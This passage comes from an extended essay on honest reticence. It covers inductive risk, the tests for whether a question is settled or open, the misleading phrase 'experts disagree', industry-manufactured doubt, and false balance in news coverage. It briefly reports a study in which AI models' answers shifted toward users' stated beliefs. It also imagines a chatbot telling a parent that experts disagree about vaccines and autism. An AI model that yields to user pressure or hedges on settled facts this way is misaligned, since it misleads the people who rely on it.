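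Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can report how likely a hypothesis is and let other people decide whether to accept it. A scientist who reports a probability of 70%, he said, has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, so she has still had to decide that her evidence was good enough. But she can usually be much surer of a cautious claim than of a bold one. For example, it is almost certain that the experts disagreed about some of these slides, even though the number of tumours is in doubt.

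Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, survey several such replies and add their own. They accept that scientists can always be wrong, but deny that this means social values should determine how much evidence is enough. They argue that letting values play this role would encourage wishful thinking and make scientific disagreements harder to resolve, because people disagree about values too. Other philosophers are less confident that careful wording solves the problem. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that even the UN's climate panel, which one defender of value-free science had cited as a model, does not avoid it.

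The dispute matters most where the evidence is uncertain. Douglas herself says there is little point in considering the consequences of a mistake when there is virtually no chance of making one. Suppose the audits and recounts make it 99.99% certain that Biden won in 2020. By the formula above, a speaker should hold back only if wrongly saying he won would be more than 9,999 times as bad as wrongly denying it, and it is hard to think of a reason why it would be.

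Inductive risk gives speakers a reason to state their standard of proof and apply it consistently. An official who accepts the first vote count when his party wins but demands a third recount when it loses can truthfully say that no count is perfect. He is still being evasive, because his real reason for doubting the count is that he dislikes the result.

### Facts that have become political

People sometimes treat a factual question as a matter of opinion because the answer has become associated with a political side. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily users could push six AI models towards a given answer on ten topics. It classified gravity, DNA and the angles of a triangle as factual, and the cause of climate change as "opinion-based", along with abortion and equal rights for LGBT people. But whether human activity is the main cause of climate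 change is a question for evidence, however much people argue about it. What governments should do about climate change depends on both facts and values.

In one part of the test, a user stated a belief and asked for a yes-or-no answer, with reasons and evidence either for or against that belief. If this instruction had no effect, about half the answers would go in the requested direction. On abortion, 79% did. On climate change, 63% did, the lowest share of all ten topics and almost the same as for whether DNA carries genetic information. The models' answers about climate change were therefore about as resistant to pressure as their answers about basic biology, though neither set was completely stable.

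Friedman also noticed that experts and the public are tempted to reject a factual conclusion because of what it seems to imply for policy. Separating the factual question from the policy question can help. A speaker can say that people are warming the climate and add that this doesn't by itself show that a carbon tax is the right response. Opponents of the tax can then accept the fact without giving up their position.

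Some listeners hear the statement that Biden won the 2020 election as a sign that the speaker belongs to the other side. That may affect how tactfully a speaker says it, but who won is still a question of fact. Otherwise, any group could make a fact unsayable by denying it strongly enough.

### Moral questions with clear answers

Some questions of value don't call for restraint either. If a pupil asks whether slavery was wrong, a history teacher who replies "people at the time had different views" is making a true statement that falsely suggests the question is still open. The usual reasons for holding back are to respect the pupil's judgment and to serve families of every political persuasion, but neither requires the teacher to pretend that both answers are reasonable.

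The teacher can see that the case against slavery is overwhelming even if he doubts that "slavery was wrong" is a fact like the date of a battle. Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true in the way that factual claims can, but he doesn't need to resolve that debate. Many defenders of slavery also relied on false claims about enslaved people, so even if he separates the factual questions from the moral one, part of their case is factually wrong.

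A more practical worry is that everyone will claim the same exception for their own convictions. Some opponents of abortion think it is as plainly wrong as slavery, and some supporters of abortion rights think the same of forcing a woman to continue a pregnancy. Strong conviction can't by itself justify a verdict, or the exception would cover nearly every moral controversy. OpenAI's rules for its models allow clear answers to some moral questions, and anyone who allows this needs a way to tell which questions qualify.

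Some factual questions have no settled answer. Economists have studied the minimum wage for decades and still disagree about how many jobs it eliminates, if any, so an economist may honestly decline to give a figure. Separating fact from value shows whether an answer needs evidence, moral argument or both, but not whether that support exists. The distinction is therefore not enough to determine whether withholding a verdict is honest.

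## Deciding whether a question is settled or open

A *settled question* has an answer that the evidence or arguments favour strongly enough for competent judges to accept it. An *open question* has several answers that informed and reasonable people can defend. Withholding a verdict is much easier to justify on an open question, so a speaker needs a way to tell the two apart. Philosophers of education have argued about how to do so for more than fifty years, because teachers have to decide whenever a controversial subject comes up in class.

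A teacher can teach a claim *directively*, aiming to persuade pupils that it is true or false, or *non-directively*, aiming only to help them understand it. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, takes this definition from the philosopher Michael Hand. The distinction depends on the teacher's aim, not her method. A science teacher who lets pupils find the boiling point of water by experiment is still teaching directively, because if they get the wrong number she will tell them they made a mistake.

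Sharing an opinion isn't the same as teaching directively either. A teacher can say "I'm a Catholic, but make up your own minds". For *The Political Classroom* (2015), the education researchers Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy studied politics classes for older high school students and found no sign that classes moved towards their teacher's ideology. But about 23% of students expected to adopt a teacher's view if they heard it, and these students were more likely to be poorer and to know less about politics.

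Teachers can misrepresent an open question as well as a settled one. One teacher in the study, Joel Kushner, asked his class to decide whether US military intelligence should use torture, then realised that his choice of readings had steered them towards "no". As Jordan (2021) recounts in *Engaging controversy in the classroom*, Hess and McAvoy concluded that he was wrong to steer his students after telling them the question was open. He could have argued openly against torture, but he left his students thinking they were deciding for themselves.

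### The behavioural test

Under the simplest test, which Charles Bailey proposed in 1971, a question is controversial if a number of people disagree about it. Later writers named this the *behavioural test*. Brett Bertucio (2016) explains in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* that Bailey thought such disputes could arise in any area of knowledge. The test is attractive because anyone can apply it without first deciding who is right.

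The weakness of Bailey's test is that somebody will disagree with almost anything. In 2014 a California assignment asked 13- and 14-year-olds to examine whether the Holocaust happened or was propaganda. Bertucio points out that the test would permit the assignment, because Holocaust deniers exist. Hand told Tes, a British magazine for teachers, that many classroom resources call for giving conflicting views equal weight regardless of whether the subject deserves it. Some teachers were treating bullying as a matter with two sides.

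Requiring a minimum percentage of dissenters before a question counts as open doesn't solve the problem. According to Earth@Home's *Controversial Issues and Complex Systems*, a third or more of Americans reject the scientific consensus on climate change. A threshold of 40% might exclude their dissent, but it would also treat as settled every moral question on which a thoughtful 35% disagreed with everyone else.

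Another problem with any threshold is that a movement with no evidence for a claim can make it "controversial" by recruiting enough believers. In *Taking a Reasoned Stance Against Misinformation* (2021), an article in the education magazine Kappan, Wayne Journell notes that about 30% of Americans believed in 2016 that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. Republicans who knew more about politics were more likely to say he was. Journell infers that many of them knew they had no evidence. They may instead have heard more of the claims circulating in their party, but either way the number of believers is a poor measure of the evidence.

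Journell has seen teachers struggle to decide whether a question is settled. When he trains them, nearly all agree that the shape of the Earth needs no debate, but they waver over Obama's birthplace because many pupils and parents strongly hold the false belief that he was born outside the United States.

Hand's main argument against the behavioural test is that if teachers stay neutral whenever people disagree, pupils will conclude that consensus, rather than evidence, justifies a belief. Warnick and Smith (2014) reply in *The Controversy Over Controversies* that maths teachers often hold back an answer, and their pupils understand that they are supposed to work it out. Tillson agrees. But the reply works only if pupils already know that an answer exists. A pupil who has heard adults argue about whether Biden won in 2020 can't tell whether a neutral teacher is setting an exercise or expressing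 a doubt.

### The epistemic test

In 1981, Robert Dearden proposed a different test, the *epistemic test*, which counts a question as controversial if people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason". The number of people on each side doesn't matter, so a question could be settled even if half the country denied the answer, and universal agreement would not be enough to settle one.

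Dearden used "reason" to mean the public knowledge, critical standards and methods of checking that people have developed so far. His example, which Bertucio quotes, is the far side of the moon. People could once reasonably disagree about what it was like, but on many points they no longer can.

Hand became the best-known defender of this test. In *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?* (2007) he used it to argue that moral objections to homosexuality are rationally indefensible, so schools should teach pupils that homosexual acts are morally acceptable. David Aldridge explains in *Reading Task*, a study guide to the article, that Hand thinks a teacher with the stronger arguments can rely on pupils to recognise them as stronger, and would need coercion only to teach a belief she couldn't defend.

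The test also limits what teachers may teach as true. Hand argued that unless pupils see a teacher as an authority on the subject, she can persuade them of an unproven belief, such as a religious one, only by non-rational means. Tillson disagrees, because some people reach religious beliefs by reasonably interpreting ambiguous evidence, and a teacher could pass on their reasons. But he worries that she would give pupils too much confidence. If she says in the same tone that dinosaurs existed and that an asteroid killed them, her pupils can't tell that the first claim is better supported.

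Tillson defends the epistemic test mainly for *momentous propositions*, his term for those where being wrong or uninformed is likely to matter a great deal. He imagines a world in which only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. A heavy smoker with lung cancer asks why nobody told him, and his doctor replies, "You never asked." The doctor hasn't lied, but he has clearly done something wrong. On this view, people who know the answer to a high-stakes question should volunteer it, so withholding it from someone who asks is even harder to defend.

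### Who decides what is reasonable?

Critics of the epistemic test usually object that someone has to judge which views are reasonable, and people disagree about that too. The philosopher David Archard made this objection, and Hand replied that conscientious people have agreed on important questions in most areas of life, including which moral reasons are good ones. Bertucio finds this claim hard to reconcile with public arguments over abortion, euthanasia and torture.

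Bertucio draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that modern moral debates never end because the sides start from different premises and no longer share a standard for choosing between them. Many opponents of same-sex marriage, for example, belong to a natural law tradition that goes back to Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. They think a union that can produce children differs morally from one that can't, while Hand sees no moral difference. Bertucio concludes that when Hand calls the opposing view unreasonable, he is really saying that it conflicts with his own assumptions. In practice, the majority of educators, or the loudest, will decide which questions are open.

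This is a fair warning against dismissing a whole moral tradition quickly, but the argument also undermines Bertucio's own view that schools should not treat the morality of racial supremacy as an open question. If judgments about what is reasonable only ever express the speaker's assumptions, he has no better ground for that view than Hand has for his view of same-sex marriage. Bertucio still wants to keep the test, and he hopes to make it workable by teaching pupils the history of the ideas behind each side.

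For factual questions, Tillson suggests relying on consensus among the relevant experts, although counting them accurately is difficult. Someone who has done a complicated sum should become more confident in the result when other people reach it independently. This suggestion is much less useful for abortion, because moral philosophers also disagree about it.

A speaker who uses the epistemic test and calls a question settled should be able to point to the evidence or argument that settles it. If she calls it open, she should be able to make a reasonable case for at least two answers, not just point out that many people disagree.

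### The political test

A teacher in a state school works for the government, and some philosophers think this should affect which views she promotes. Petrovic (2016), who has defended the *political test*, explains it in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy*. Under this test, a question is controversial when the public values of a liberal democratic state, which include basic rights and liberties, entail no answer to it. These values imply that slavery is wrong, but they don't settle whether God exists.

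Hand objects that this confuses what a state may force on people with what a school may teach. What people eat is a private matter that the government shouldn't dictate, but schools can still encourage healthy eating. According to Aldridge's guide, he also points out that philosophers disagree about which values the state endorses.

Journell describes a looser test, which he attributes to the political theorist Amy Gutmann, that treats a question as settled when society has widely agreed on the answer. In 2021 he wrote that American society had agreed that businesses must not turn customers away because of their race, but had not yet agreed about same-sex couples. Under this test, pupils could therefore defend a business that refused to serve same-sex couples, but not one that refused customers because of their race.

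This version gives answers that vary by place and change with majority opinion. In 2017 the campaign group Equality Now found that some countries legally permitted marital rape. If public opinion in one of those countries matched the law, a teacher there could apply the test and present marital rape as acceptable. Petrovic's version is stronger because it appeals to rights, which do not disappear when most people stop caring about them. But it still depends on courts and lawmakers to interpret those rights, and majorities influence who becomes a judge or lawmaker.

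Hess and McAvoy ask instead whether a question is politically live. Under their *politically authentic* test, teachers should present a political issue as open if it appears on ballots, in courts, in party platforms or in similar places. The aim is to prepare pupils for the arguments they will meet as citizens. Used alone, the test can make a settled question count as open if organised deniers hold office. Journell's example is the security of mail-in voting, which became a live political issue after the 2020 election even though the available data showed that mail-in voting was secure.

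Hess doesn't apply the test to facts like these. In a 2017 interview with Kappan, she said that human-caused climate change is settled and that the policy response is open.

### The tests applied to four questions

The table uses Petrovic's version of the political test.

| Question | Behavioural test | Epistemic test | Political test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are people causing climate change? | Open | Settled: yes | Open, because public values don't say what warms the planet |
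| Who won the 2020 US presidential election? | Open | Settled: Joe Biden | Open, because public values say that the winner should govern, not who won |
| Should same-sex couples be allowed to marry? | Open | Disputed | Settled: yes, if equal rights include marriage |
| Should abortion be legal? | Open | Open | Open, because both sides appeal to basic rights |

The behavioural test gives the same answer every time, so it can't help a speaker choose. It correctly classes abortion as an open question, but for a poor reason, which is that people disagree about it. If every opponent of abortion moved abroad, there might be no disagreement left in the country, but the arguments about the moral status of a fetus would be as strong as before.

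The political test goes wrong on the first two questions because they are factual. Its defenders could reasonably limit it to moral and political questions and leave factual ones to science and other forms of inquiry. According to Tillson, some philosophers divide questions in roughly this way.

The tests can give different results for same-sex marriage. Hand thinks the case against it is indefensible and Bertucio does not, but the political test doesn't require resolving their dispute, because a state may owe same-sex couples equal treatment even if some citizens have a reasonable religious view of marriage that excludes such couples. Journell argues that teachers can now present same-sex marriage as settled because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Obergefell v. Hodges* required every state to allow it. This argument is more convincing for civil marriage than for whether a church should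 bless a same-sex couple, which the court did not decide.

The epistemic test is the one that matters for judging whether a silent speaker is hiding a known answer, because it determines whether the answer is known. The other tests can still supply useful information. A speaker may truthfully report that a third of Americans reject the science of climate change, or that a question is before the courts, but she misleads her listener if she offers either fact as evidence that nobody knows the answer.

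Journell and Hess disagree about how this applies in a civics class. Journell thinks a science teacher should present human-caused climate change as settled, but a civics teacher may treat it as open so that pupils learn to examine different kinds of evidence. Hess calls it "highly problematic" to have students debate whether climate change is occurring. Hess has the better argument, because a civics teacher can achieve most of what Journell wants without treating the science as open, by asking why some senators reject it, who benefits and how the dispute affects legislation.

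### How questions become settled or reopen

Hess uses *tipping* to describe a question moving between open and settled. Journell gives the example of slavery, which many Americans regarded as an open question until the Thirteenth Amendment abolished it. He also borrows Hess's example of President Franklin Roosevelt's order to imprison Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Most people accepted the order at the time, and the Supreme Court upheld it. In the following decades more people questioned it, and by 1988, when Congress approved payments to survivors, the settled view was that it had been wrong.

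In these cases public opinion changed more than the quality of the arguments. The case against imprisoning people for their ancestry was already strong in 1942, and it would be odd to say that the order was justified until enough Americans turned against it. Dearden's definition of reason is hard to reconcile with this. Bertucio objects that Dearden ties reason to the standards of a particular time, which leaves no room for a society whose moral reasoning is poor. It seems better to say that Americans in 1942 treated the question as settled when it wasn't, or settled it the wrong way.

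Agreement can also be a bad sign. Petrovic describes work by Richard Hartsell and Susan Harden on the American policies of grouping pupils by ability and allowing schools to become racially segregated again. Both policies have become less controversial, which Hartsell and Harden regard as a step backwards.

New evidence or a new argument can properly reopen a settled question. The question of who won the 2020 presidential election would reopen if investigators found tens of thousands of forged ballots in the closest states, but not if a poll showed that more Americans doubted the result. A legal change can reopen a question in politics without changing its merits. When the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, it ended the constitutional right to abortion, but the moral arguments on each side stayed the same.

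People sometimes declare a question closed to win the argument. Hess and McAvoy met teachers who already wanted to teach same-sex marriage as settled and who compared opposition to it with racism. Bertucio observes that opponents saw such a declaration as just another attack in a continuing fight. Someone who says the debate is over therefore needs evidence or arguments as much as someone who says it continues.

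Thoughtful people will still disagree about whether some questions are settled. Dearden admitted that he had no solution, and wondered whether the answer simply depends on who has the power to enforce his view. Sætra (2019) argues in *Teaching Controversial Issues* that the whole debate over criteria rests on false assumptions. Hand was still defending the epistemic test against its critics in *Revisited* (2025).

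In borderline cases, a speaker can give a verdict and say how settled she thinks the question is. Warnick and Smith recommend *soft-directive* teaching, in which the teacher says which position seems most reasonable, gives her reasons and asks pupils to consider why she might be wrong. Tillson objects to using this approach for everything, because a teacher who sounds as tentative about whether dinosaurs existed as about why they died out misleads her pupils about whether they existed. The approach is better suited to questions that are nearly settled. In 2015 a teacher could have told her class that she thought the argument over same-sex marriage was nearly finished, explained why, and set out the best case she knew for the other side.

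## When "experts disagree" is a false statement

People who don't want to say whether a question is settled often say that experts disagree about it. Although this sounds neutral, it is a factual claim about what a group of people believe, and it can be wrong. If a parent asks a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism and it replies that experts disagree, it leaves her question unanswered and misinforms her about what doctors believe.

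### What the phrase claims

Nobody can check the claim without knowing four things:

- the *proposition* in dispute
- the *group* of experts
- the *share* of the group that accepts the proposition, rejects it or is undecided
- the *date*, since experts change their minds

"Experts disagree about climate change" doesn't specify which experts or what they disagree about. It is true if it means that economists dispute how high a carbon tax should be, but badly misleading if it means that climate scientists are divided over whether people are warming the planet. A speaker who is thinking of the tax when a listener asks about the warming has answered a different question.

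A small change in a claim can greatly change the share of experts who agree with it. *CLIMATE-FEVER* (2020), a collection of claims about the climate with evidence for and against them, quotes a survey in which 97% of scientists agreed that global temperatures had risen over the past 100 years, 84% personally believed that human-induced warming was occurring, and 74% agreed that the available evidence substantiated it. The same survey could be reported as showing that scientists almost all agree, or that about a quarter of them were not convinced by the evidence.

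Whether "experts disagree" is accurate also depends on which experts are meant and when. A writer for NASA (2013) suggested that specialists in how radiation passes through the atmosphere reached consensus on climate change in the 1980s, atmospheric scientists by the mid-1990s, and oceanographers and ice specialists in the early 2000s. The writer had no data to test this. If it is right, "experts disagree" would have been a fair description of oceanographers in 1990, but not of radiation specialists.

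### Ninety-seven against three

If 97 of 100 specialists accept a claim and 3 reject it, "experts disagree" is literally true, because one dissenter is enough. *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias* quotes the economist Justin Wolfers, who complained that on any issue "there's always at least one idiot willing to claim the spotlight". If he is right, "experts disagree" is almost always literally true and so tells the listener almost nothing.

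The phrase misleads by what it implies. Listeners assume that the speaker would have said so if nearly every specialist accepted the claim, so they conclude that a substantial number reject it. A speaker who knows about the 97 and says only "experts disagree" creates *false balance*, which means presenting positions as comparably supported when they are not.

| Statement | What it literally says | What it implies | If the split is 97 to 3 | If the split is 55 to 45 |
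|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Experts disagree." | At least one expert rejects what others accept | Each side has substantial support | True but misleading | Accurate |
| "Most experts agree." | More than half accept the claim | A clear majority accepts it, but perhaps not nearly all | True but too weak | True but misleading |
| "97 (or 55) of 100 accept it." | The exact count | These 100 are typical of the field | Accurate | Accurate |

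The exact count can still mislead if the 100 specialists are not typical of their profession. Even if they are a random sample of a much larger profession, 97 in favour means only that the true share is probably between 91% and 99%. With 55 in favour, it is probably between 45% and 65%, so the survey doesn't show which side has the majority.

Experts can also agree about the direction of an effect but not its size. Imagine that 100 specialists all think a proposed carbon tax would cut emissions, but 35 expect a cut of less than 5%, 40 expect between 5% and 15%, and 25 expect more. A politician who says that "experts disagree about whether the tax would work" should say what he means by "work". He is wrong if he means cutting emissions at all, but he may be right if he means cutting them by at least 10%.

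"Experts disagree" is false when none of the relevant experts reject the claim. The speaker may be counting a retired engineer as a climate scientist, or remembering a dispute that ended twenty years ago. Finding out whether experts disagree requires asking them or reading what they have published.

### Counting scientific papers

The best-known study of agreement on climate change was published in 2013 by John Cook and colleagues. Volunteers read the abstracts of 11,944 scientific papers from 1991 to 2011 and classified each by its position on whether people are causing global warming.

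| Position in the abstract | Papers | Share of all papers | Share of papers with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses human-caused warming | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Rejects it | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Says the cause is uncertain | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Takes no position | 7,930 | 66.4% | – |

The 97% figure therefore leaves out two-thirds of the papers. Critics objected to this and pointed out that the volunteers had classified only 64 abstracts as explicitly stating that people caused more than half of the warming. The other abstracts that endorsed human-caused warming said that people contribute to it without saying how much, or took it for granted. The critics are right that "97% of papers say people cause most of the warming" goes beyond what the volunteers found.

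It is a mistake to count a paper as doubting human-caused warming because its abstract takes no position. A biologist writing about fish in a warming sea has no reason to argue about what is warming it. When Cook and colleagues asked scientists to rate their own papers, those who replied rated more than half of the papers with no position in the abstract as endorsing human-caused warming. Among the self-rated papers that took a position, 97.2% endorsed it. Only 14% of the scientists replied, but their answers suggest that the abstracts understated agreement.

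In a later count, *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021), Lynas et al. examined a random 3,000 of the 88,125 climate papers published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical of human-caused warming. They then searched the whole set for words likely to appear in sceptical papers, and found 28. Their figure of more than 99% is the share of all papers that were not sceptical, including those that don't discuss the cause of warming, so it is best read as a measure of how rare published dissent has become.

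Counting papers can misrepresent how many scientists hold a view, since a scientist who writes twenty papers counts twenty times. But there are so few dissenting papers that no reasonable way of counting would show an evenly divided field.

### Asking economists and philosophers

In 2011 the University of Chicago's business school began regularly asking a panel of leading American economists whether they agreed with statements about policy. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) analysed the answers to 80 of these questions. Only 6% of the answers opposed the consensus, and on 32 questions none did.

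These figures depend on a generous definition of consensus. One question asked whether the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise economic growth by at least 1% in 2012. Of the panel, 54% disagreed, 41% were uncertain and nobody agreed. Gordon and Dahl counted this as consensus because no two economists took opposite sides. Telling the public that economists agreed the policies would fall short would still have been misleading, since two in five weren't sure. Under a stricter definition that treated "uncertain" as a separate answer, 30% of answers differed from the most common one.

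The economists agreed more when they had more research to rely on. Questions with a large academic literature drew 25 percentage points fewer "uncertain" answers and 8 points fewer answers opposing the consensus than questions nobody had studied. The panel split almost equally between agreeing, disagreeing and being unsure about whether fracking for natural gas would significantly increase American exports, a question with little research and no obvious political divide.

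Every panel member worked at one of seven top universities, so their answers may not represent economists elsewhere. Gordon and Dahl did not find that economists from the same department or graduate school agreed with each other more than with the rest of the panel. That is some evidence against rival camps, but it can't rule out a bias that all seven departments share. Some critics suspect that economists' answers follow the politics of highly educated city dwellers. An earlier survey by Fuchs and colleagues found that specialists' policy positions were closely related to their values.

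Shared politics are a bigger worry in philosophy, where experiments can seldom settle a dispute. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and again in 2020. The Point's *where the light is better* describes the surveys as an overview of the state of the discipline. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited to take the 2020 survey, known as the PhilPapers survey, 1,785 completed it.

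On some questions, "philosophers disagree" is accurate. When philosophers were asked for the best general theory of ethics, 37% favoured one based on character, 32% one based on duties and 31% one based on consequences, with some choosing more than one. Their answers to other questions were much more lopsided. About 82% said abortion in the first three months is permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 13% said it is not. Someone who says only that "philosophers disagree about abortion" leaves out a majority of six to one.

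That majority doesn't settle the moral question. In the same survey, 53% of philosophers favoured socialism and 30% capitalism, so many may have started from similar political assumptions. *Reasons for Concern* (2019), by a politically diverse team of philosophers and social psychologists, argues that philosophers rely more than scientists on colleagues' criticism to catch mistakes, and that this criticism works less well when colleagues share the same politics. Bourget and Chalmers didn't present their results as a guide to which views are true, because they weren't sure that philosophers tend to converge on the truth. An honest speaker can report the six-to-one majority and still call the question open.

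### How companies manufactured doubt

In January 1954, after several studies linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers. It told readers that there was "no agreement among the authorities regarding what the cause is". Some scientists were undecided at the time, but the companies also set up a research committee, paid for studies of other possible causes and helped journalists find scientists who had doubts.

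In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and tobacco companies went on disputing the link for decades. "Doubt is our product," an executive at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in 1969. The industry could keep customers without convincing them that cigarettes were safe, as long as those customers thought the experts were still undecided.

Other industries copied the method. In 1991 the Western Fuels Association, which supplied coal to power companies, ran a $510,000 campaign mainly to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". The campaign used dissenting scientists as spokesmen.

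The dissenters in such campaigns may be sincere, but the companies create a false impression that there are a lot of them. If 3 specialists out of 100 appear in half of all news reports, the audience may think they speak for half the field. Ordinary journalism can have a similar effect without anyone paying for it. Gordon and Dahl blame the public's impression that economists are sharply divided partly on debates that pair people with opposite views, and partly on politicians' advisers, who have to defend a policy in public whatever they say about it in private.

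### When people overstate agreement

A speaker can also overstate how much experts agree, or how strong their agreement is as evidence.

Agreement among experts is stronger evidence the more independently they reached it. Suppose each of the 100 specialists decides alone and has only a 55% chance of being right. If the claim was as likely as not beforehand, a 97 to 3 split would make the odds in its favour (0.55/0.45)⁹⁴, or more than 150 million to one. (The exponent is 94 because each of the 3 dissenters cancels out one supporter.) But if all 97 rely on the same study, an error in it would make them all wrong, so their number adds almost no evidence beyond the study itself.

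A statement about what experts believe can be true even when the experts are wrong. In 1975, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Anyone who said so then would have described medical opinion correctly, though in the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium was a major cause.

Scientists can also announce a consensus too early, as some did over the origin of COVID-19. In February 2020, about seven weeks after China reported the outbreak, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They wrote that scientists from several countries "overwhelmingly conclude that this coronavirus originated in wildlife".

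The letter conflated the claim that the virus came from wildlife with the claim that it didn't reach the public through a laboratory. A researcher could collect a virus from a bat, catch it in the laboratory and pass it on to the public. Genetic evidence of a wildlife origin therefore couldn't rule out a lab accident.

The signatories also looked more independent than they were. Emails described in U.S. Right to Know's *EcoHealth Alliance orchestrated key scientists’ statement on “natural origin” of SARS-CoV-2* show that Peter Daszak drafted the letter and wanted readers to see it as "simply a letter from leading scientists". Daszak was president of EcoHealth Alliance, which had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under suspicion. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group, but the emails are a fair reason for concern.

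In March 2020 Kristian Andersen, Edward Holmes and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that nobody had engineered SARS-CoV-2, and said they found no laboratory scenario plausible. *Featured Files* (2026), from Rand Paul's Senate office, announced the July 2026 release of private messages among them. Andersen had put the chance of a lab origin at 30%, and Holmes at 20% and later 10%, according to *NEW DOC DROP*, a press release from Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

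Paul's release contrasts these estimates with the paper's claim that nobody had manipulated the virus, but a natural virus can also escape from a lab. The estimates conflict more clearly with the scientists' dismissal of every laboratory scenario, if they held both views at the same time. The release doesn't date the estimates. Holmes, Rambaut and colleagues have since defended their conclusion in *COVID conspiracy theories are making it harder to prevent the next pandemic* (2025), citing a series of later reports and papers that also favour an animal origin.

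For years, people on both sides of the debate over COVID-19's origin made claims about what "most experts" thought with "no hard data to back it up", as John Halstead put it (quoted in Medical Brief). Halstead proposed a survey and carried it out with Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, who reported the results in *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024). They invited 1,138 experts, mostly virologists and epidemiologists, and 168 from 47 countries completed it.

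On average, these experts put the chance of a natural origin at 77% and the chance of a research accident at 21%. The median for a natural origin was 90%, and a quarter of the experts put it above 95%. But one in five thought there was at least an even chance of some other origin, and about half said that major gaps remained in the research. The low response rate makes these figures uncertain, and the researchers excluded people in countries without political freedom, including China. Even so, the results don't fit either "scientists have ruled out a lab leak" or "experts are evenly split".

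A WHO advisory group of 27 experts (2025) reached a similarly qualified conclusion. It found that the weight of available evidence suggested the virus had spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could not fully evaluate every hypothesis because China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories.

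Whether experts disagree about the origin of COVID-19 depends on which experts the speaker means. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports that virologists who study pandemic origins are much less divided than US intelligence agencies, some of which favour a lab accident with low to moderate confidence. The Trump administration went well beyond either group in 2025 by replacing some government pages about COVID-19 with one called "Lab Leak: The True Origins of COVID-19".

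The scientists who claimed a consensus in February 2020 may well have been right about where the virus came from, but they told the public that the question was more settled than it was. Anyone who later learned that Daszak had drafted their letter, or that Andersen and Holmes had privately given a lab origin substantial odds, had reason to trust the next announcement less.

### What to say instead

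A speaker can usually replace "experts disagree" with something almost as short and much more informative.

| What the speaker knows | A more accurate reply |
|---|---|
| Nearly all specialists accept the claim | "Nearly all climate scientists think people are warming the planet." |
| Most accept it, but a sizeable minority doesn't | "In a 2024 survey, about four in five experts thought COVID-19 probably had a natural origin." |
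| No view has a majority | "Philosophers are split between several theories of ethics." |
| Specialists agree on the direction but not the size | "They all expect the tax to cut emissions, but they disagree about how much." |
| Many specialists are undecided | "About half the panel said no, and most of the others weren't sure." |
| The dispute is mainly among non-specialists | "Scientists agree about this, but many voters don't." |
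| The speaker hasn't checked | "I don't know what specialists think about this." |

A speaker who has a good reason to withhold her own verdict can use any of these, because reporting what experts think doesn't commit her to agreeing with them. If she has room for another sentence, she can say why they disagree, since "they disagree because nobody has studied it much" is more useful to a listener than a percentage.

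Some facts can be stated without citing experts. "Most experts agree that Joe Biden won the 2020 election" is true, but it makes a counted and audited result sound like a professional opinion. Simply stating that Biden won is more accurate.

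## "There are many perspectives" and the effect of balanced answers

"Experts disagree" can be checked, but "There are many perspectives" is so vague that it is almost never false, because a few people with different views are enough to make it true. A chatbot could truthfully say it about the shape of the Earth, since some people think the Earth is flat, others think it is a sphere, and geographers describe it as slightly flattened at the poles.

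A speaker who says "there are many perspectives" leaves out whose they are, how many people hold them and how well the evidence supports them, so the listener has to guess. By Grice's maxim of relation, she will assume that the speaker mentioned them because they bear on her question. If she asked whether the Earth is flat, the reply implies that it might be. She knows enough about the Earth to ignore this, but if she had asked whether a new vaccine is safe, she might not know enough to correct the impression.

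"Perspective" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a position on a question or the situation from which someone sees it. In the second sense, a waiter, a café owner and an economist have different perspectives on the minimum wage even if they all expect the same number of job losses. A speaker who says there are many perspectives on a policy, meaning only that it affects people differently, can therefore seem to be reporting a dispute.

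A reply can mislead without saying "there are many perspectives." If it gives each side one paragraph, readers may assume that the sides have similar support, even if every sentence is true. The choice of question can mislead too. In 2018 a BBC local radio station planned a debate between a Green Party campaigner and a climate change denier on whether climate change is real. The campaigner refused to take part. A debate on how quickly Britain should cut its emissions could have had two sides without implying any doubt about the science.

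### Diversity among whom?

A speaker who says "there are many perspectives" may mean that the public disagrees, that experts disagree, or that more than one side has good arguments. These don't always occur together.

| Question | The public | Specialists | Good arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are people warming the planet? | Divided | Nearly unanimous | On one side |
| Is abortion in the first three months permissible? | Divided | About six philosophers to one say yes | On both sides |
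| Would a higher minimum wage cost many jobs? | Divided | Divided | On both sides |

"There are many perspectives" is true of all three questions, so it can't help a listener tell them apart. A speaker can avoid the problem by saying which kind of diversity she means.

### How newspapers balanced climate change

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examines how the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. In a sample of 636 of the 3,543 news articles, 340 dealt with whether people were contributing to the warming.

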